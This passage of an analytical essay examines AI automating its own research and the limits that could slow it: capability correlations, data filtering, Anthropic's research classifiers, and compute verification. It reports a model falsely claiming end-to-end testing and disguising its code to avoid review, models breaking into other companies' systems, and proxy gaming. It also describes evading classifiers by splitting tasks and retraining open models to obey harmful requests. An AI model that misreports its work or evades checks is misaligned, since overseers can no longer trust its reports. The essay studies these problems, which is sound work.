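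The Huxiu essay suggests looking at how results are checked. A computer can't check a new model design the way it can check a proof. Researchers often have only a substitute measure, such as a test score, and an AI that improves itself against that measure may learn to exploit the measure's flaws while its real ability declines. The risk grows as AI takes over the judging as well as the research. This may not slow progress for long, since companies would notice a model that customers disliked, but it could waste months of computing power.

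Experts were already divided before these figures existed. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop the Georgetown University think tank held in July 2025, describes two opposing views. Some observers think companies' growing use of AI shows that full automation is coming, perhaps with rapid progress that people can neither understand nor control. Others see this use as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers have always used.

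An eightfold increase in code fits both views, because better tools have made programmers more productive for decades without setting off an explosion. A rate of progress that doubles and then stays constant also fits both. If AI is an ordinary tool, its effect should level off once everyone uses it, but if a strong loop has begun, each improvement should arrive sooner than the last. METR's assessment covers only about a year of faster progress, which is too short to distinguish the two, but two more years of similar measurements would probably be enough.

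### Indirect routes

AI can also speed up its own development without working on a model, most directly by helping to design chips. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had found a simpler version of a circuit for one of Google's future AI chips. Better chips give companies more computing power for the same money, which would ease the shortage that limits the software loop.

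This loop is much slower. Even if AI designed a chip in a week, a factory would still have to make it, and companies would have to build data centres with enough electricity and cooling. The Huxiu essay points out that such expansion takes years. A new chip material would take longer still, because manufacturers would first have to change how they make chips. Eth and Davidson leave hardware out of their model for this reason, but add that an explosion would be more likely in reality than in their model, because the supply of chips would grow.

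Mathematics can help more quickly, since a better algorithm doesn't have to be manufactured. AlphaEvolve also found a way to make one important calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened the whole training run by only about 1%, because the calculation was a small part of it, but that was still worthwhile for a company that spends so much on training.

Famous theorems usually matter less in practice. AI models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, but OpenAI's October method for doing so, with its exponent of 9/4, probably won't make them far cheaper to run. The methods with the best exponents have generally been faster only for matrices too large for any real computer. Pure mathematics is more likely to help AI by providing checkable problems for training.

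Ordinary work for customers may be the most important indirect way that AI speeds up its own development, because it pays for chips. OpenAI explains that as models improve, customers can afford to have more work done, and that usage-based pricing turns this into revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first part of 2026, it grew at an annualized rate of eightfold.

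Todd asks whether Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, could keep that up once it made up most of the total. It couldn't for long, because at that rate a company with revenue in the tens of billions of dollars would outgrow the whole world economy within about four years. But slower growth could still pay for many more chips. On Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the computing power for experiments speeds up software research by 41%, as much as doubling the number of researchers. Revenue from a model that only answered customers' calls and processed invoices could therefore speed up AI research considerably, even if people did all of that research.

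## Whether AI for ordinary work can be kept out of research

Ordinary work pays for AI research, but the two are also linked more directly, because a customer can ask the model that processes invoices to do research. Any plan that gives AI most work but reserves some science for people has to prevent this, and so does a limit on automated AI R&D. Developers could try to build models that are bad at research, or sell capable models and refuse research requests. Neither would stop developers from using AI for research themselves, so outsiders would also have to check what they do.

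### Good at office work, bad at research

Test scores suggest that a model's abilities at different kinds of work are closely linked. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared the scores of 96 versions of leading models on the same 12 tests. Four tests imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and banking tasks, and the other eight cover subjects such as academic knowledge and scientific programming. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the rest. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.79, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The work tests were almost as closely related to the academic tests as to one another.

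Zhu also predicted each model's score on a work test from its average on the other 11 tests. That average explained 77% of the differences between models, compared with 81% for a prediction that allowed for several separate abilities. The link is partly due to newer models tending to be better at everything, but Zhu found no separate ability for paid work even after adjusting for release date. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) likewise finds that one general factor explains 75% of the differences among 156 models, but it uses scores from the same organisation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

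Models that are good at one kind of task are not always good at others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of general knowledge, though some of its correlations may be based on as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a second pattern, "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's models, which are often strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. A model's abilities can therefore be uneven, but the strength in this case is coding, the skill that AI research needs most.

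These studies can't rule out building an AI that does office work well and research poorly, because the companies were trying to make their models better at nearly everything. But the two kinds of work overlap a lot. An accountant who wants to know why two ledgers don't match makes a guess, works out what else would be true if the guess were right, and checks, as a scientist does when testing a hypothesis.

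Today's models do lag in research. In June, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. In September it concluded the same about Mythos 5.1, although that model had made some of its largest gains in long professional tasks. This fits Erdil and Barnett's expectation that AI will take over many other jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work.

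The lag probably won't last, because many of the faults that make a model a poor researcher also annoy other customers. Anthropic documented shortcomings in Mythos 5 that a bank would want fixed as much as a laboratory would. For example, the model falsely reported testing some work from end to end, and it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

General models are also improving quickly at tasks from AI research. *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark, reports scores on PostTrainBench, a test that gives an agent ten hours on one chip to improve another model by training it further. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025. Fable 5 scored 41.8%.

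An AI system can be built for research without being able to do ordinary work. AlphaFold, for example, is excellent at predicting protein structures but can't process payroll. Companies could similarly build a separate narrow system for each ordinary task, such as reading invoices or spotting faulty parts. That can work well when a task recurs millions of times in the same form, but a lot of paid work is less repetitive.

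Narrow systems can also be cheap. Clark reports that a start-up called Intology produced a specialised language model for Bubble, a company that helps people build apps without code, and cut the cost about 105-fold. But Intology's AI research system designed and trained that model. Automated AI research might be the cheapest way for a society to get thousands of narrow systems.

### Removing what a model knows

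Developers can also try to keep knowledge of a particular field out of a general model. Most research on this is about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, but the same methods might work on knowledge of how to train AI.

One method, unlearning, changes a model after training so that it does badly on the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) warn in *DETER* that a user who can train the model further can quickly undo this. Filtering, in which developers remove documents on the subject before training, is harder to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested it on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites the result that a filtered model was ten times as resistant to deliberate retraining as models given the best safeguards after training.

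Glarou and Jaggi went further by alternating normal training steps, which make a model better at predicting text, with steps that made it worse at predicting medical text. Their model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, which steers knowledge of biology into a chosen part of the model so that developers can remove it. This preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did, but took extra computing power.

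These are advances in keeping specific facts out of a model, though the main results come from models far smaller than the leading ones. Keeping out research ability would be much harder. A developer could filter out every paper on training language models, but the model would still have the programming and statistics skills that customers pay for. If it could search the web, it could also retrieve the missing papers. In other sciences, filtering would also remove knowledge useful for ordinary work. Without medical knowledge, for example, a model would be little help with medical research but also a poor assistant in a hospital.

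### Refusing research requests

A company can instead leave the ability in the model and block customers from using it. Anthropic began doing this for some AI research in June 2026. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, programs that check requests for forbidden subjects. Anthropic says one set of classifiers looks for work on frontier language models, such as building the software that trains a model across many chips, or designing the chips.

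At first, Anthropic had Fable 5 give less effective help with such requests without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling the plan "appalling" and Dean Ball calling it "shockingly hostile". Critics also feared that it would hinder academic research. Anthropic apologised within days and made the limit visible. Its apps now tell users when a request is passed to a less capable model, and programmers get a reason when a request is refused. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limit altogether.

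Anthropic doesn't apply this limit to itself, so although the limit could slow rivals, it doesn't keep AI out of AI research. Claude writes most of the company's code, including code for AI research. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers whose models might be just as dangerous but less well protected.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the non-profit research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule. He would bar the company with the best model from using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else use it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn’t advance," he wrote, according to Fortune. But the frontier could still advance, because the company in second place could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to that company instead. The rule might still slow progress, but somebody would have to check that the leader complied.

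AI research is also hard to recognise from a request. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* calls the border between frontier language models and other AI research "extremely blurry", and some of that other research is about safety. Someone who asks for help keeping a program running on 1,000 chips may be training a language model or forecasting the weather. A company could also hide its purpose by splitting a project into small programming tasks that each look innocent.

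Suppose that 100 of every million requests involve frontier AI development and the classifiers catch 90 of them. If they flag 0.03% of all requests, or 300 per million, the other 210 flagged requests come from people doing something else. The true proportions could be better or worse, but Anthropic acknowledges that it prioritized wide coverage over precision to release Fable 5 sooner.

A refusal may not hinder a determined researcher much either. Clark reports that Anthropic's less capable Opus 5 scored 34.1% on PostTrainBench, against 41.8% for Fable 5. When Intology ran Opus 5 inside its own research software, the score rose to 44.7%, so on this test better software more than made up for the weaker model.

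Anthropic has gone further in restricting biology. In August 2026, it was still routing Fable 5 requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and said Fable 5 therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A company can evidently sell a general model while keeping the model's best abilities out of much of one science. Anthropic did this to prevent biological weapons, and the lost drug research was an unwanted side effect.

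Biology is probably easier to recognise than AI research, because a request that names a virus or a toxin is clearly about biology. Anthropic now lets vetted life scientists use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions, so access depends partly on who is asking. A similar scheme could give hospitals and insurers a full model and AI developers a weaker one, but it would require checking that customers didn't share their access with others.

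Refusals also work only while a model runs on its developer's computers. Before releasing its open model Inkling, the start-up Thinking Machines retrained some copies to obey harmful requests and tested how dangerous they were, Clark reports. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it too. The Institute for Progress estimates that open models are around eight months behind the best ones, so withholding a research ability may delay its spread by only about that long.

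### What outsiders can check

A limit on AI companies' own research needs someone outside the companies to check it. The easiest thing to observe is computing power, because leading models need huge numbers of expensive chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. The Institute for Progress describes four ways to check how a company uses its chips:

- Meters in a data centre could record power use and a few other signals, which give clues to what kind of work the chips are doing.
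- Secure parts inside the chips could certify facts about their use without revealing the company's data.
- Inspectors could have a small sample of the work run again to see whether it matches what the company declared.
- An AI system that both sides trust could examine confidential records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

If 1% of a company's computing jobs break the rules and inspectors recheck 300 jobs at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that does (1 − 0.99^300). They would still have to recognise it as a violation, and sampling would not help if the company did the forbidden work in a data centre it hadn't declared. The institute expects that intelligence agencies would have to look for hidden data centres.

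Meters may be able to distinguish training from everyday use, because the two put different demands on chips. They are much less likely to show what an agent is working on, because writing code for the next model takes much the same kind of computation as writing code for a supermarket. Meters could therefore help to limit training runs and large experiments, and this would slow AI R&D, which depends on experiments. They would be almost useless for keeping AI out of mathematics, where an agent can find a proof without training anything.

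None of these methods is ready. The Institute for Progress says that "barely 50 people" in the world work on them, even by optimistic measures. No organisation is responsible for making them usable in time. Equipment is also scarce, since a rack of the latest servers can cost over $3 million. The institute proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how to use small groups of chips. Teams could win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated.

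The American government could probably enforce a limit on its own companies without this technology, by threatening legal action. A reliable agreement with China would be much harder. The institute says that such an agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

Audits could reveal things that chips can't, such as whether a person or an agent designed an experiment. But METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company may keep the most informative findings from the public. Companies disclose little of this information, and the law seldom requires them to. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to reveal that its models had broken into other companies' systems.

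The institute wants companies to publish how much computing power they use for experiments designed by AI and how often people review the work, but it doesn't want the law to require this. This weakens its plan, because officials would need these figures to tell whether a company had crossed a threshold, and a company close to one would have good reason to keep them private.

Better checks might not be enough if companies distrust one another. Clark summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a mathematical model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two companies develop a technology that becomes more likely to cause a disaster as it advances. Each company would rather stop second. With little trust, disaster is certain. With moderate trust, detecting somewhat faster whether a company has stopped can make things worse, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Only very fast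 detection makes an early stop stable again. The model leaves out disagreement between real companies about how large the danger is.

### Where OpenAI's chips went

If a limit frees up chips, they may go to other AI research. Most did in August 2026, when OpenAI imposed new security rules on its Astra model because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

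These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the work that OpenAI analysed. For every 1,000 chips in use before the change, the number working on Astra-class models fell from roughly 255 to 104, while the number working on other models rose from about 745 to 873. The total fell by only about 2%.

The figures cover one week and one kind of training, reinforcement learning, at a company that was already recovering from an earlier shutdown. Also, the new rules were about security, and nobody had asked OpenAI to do less research. But OpenAI says the pattern fits its researchers' accounts of finding other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra.

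The Institute for Progress's plan relies on companies moving chips to customers or safety work. But a limit on one model, or on one kind of experiment, could leave a company doing as much AI research as before, because it could use the freed chips for other research. Such a limit could still be worthwhile if the aim was to keep the most dangerous model in a secure place. To slow AI R&D as a whole, a government would have to limit all the computing power a company uses for research, or check where the freed chips went. OpenAI says debates about the pace of AI should consider what happens to computing power under new controls.

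### What universities and journals could enforce

Universities and journals have no say over data centres, but they control degrees, jobs and publication, so they could adopt a norm that people should do frontier science themselves. However, a scientist can ask a model for a hypothesis at home and present it as her own, and nobody can watch a researcher for three years the way chess organisers watch players for a few hours.

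Asking researchers to disclose their use of AI hasn't worked well so far. Gross and colleagues found that, among recent dissertations, many more contained AI writing than disclosed any use of AI. Ideas that came from AI would be even harder to detect than its writing. A strict norm against using AI in research would also put honest scientists at a disadvantage, since colleagues who ignored it could publish more.

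Heidari and Mohseni's rule that scientists must be able to explain and defend their results is much easier to enforce. An examiner may not know who thought of a proof, but can ask the candidate why the third step works and what would go wrong without one of the assumptions. The Leiden Declaration suggests a human account of a proof's main ideas, and journals could require one without knowing how much of the work AI had done. Similarly, arXiv can limit how many papers each person submits without knowing this.

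Academic norms would do very little to pace AI R&D. Most frontier AI research happens inside companies, which can keep their results secret and don't need a journal's permission to train a model. To pace this research, governments would have to limit the companies. They have a reasonable chance of enforcing such limits at home because there are few of these companies and each needs many chips.

Aguirre's cap on the computation used to train a model would be easier to check than a threshold for automation, because inspectors could estimate it from the chips used and how long they ran. But a fixed cap becomes looser as software improves, so governments would have to keep lowering it. If training became twice as efficient each year, after three years the same cap would allow models that had needed eight times as much computation when it was set.

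Neither approach would do much to keep people doing science themselves, which is what Togelius wants. Companies can't reliably tell research from other work, and universities can't see where ideas come from. A government that shared his aim would probably do better to pay people to do research than to try to keep AI out of it. It could, for example, fund more posts for young scientists and ask applicants to defend their plans in person, without a model's help.
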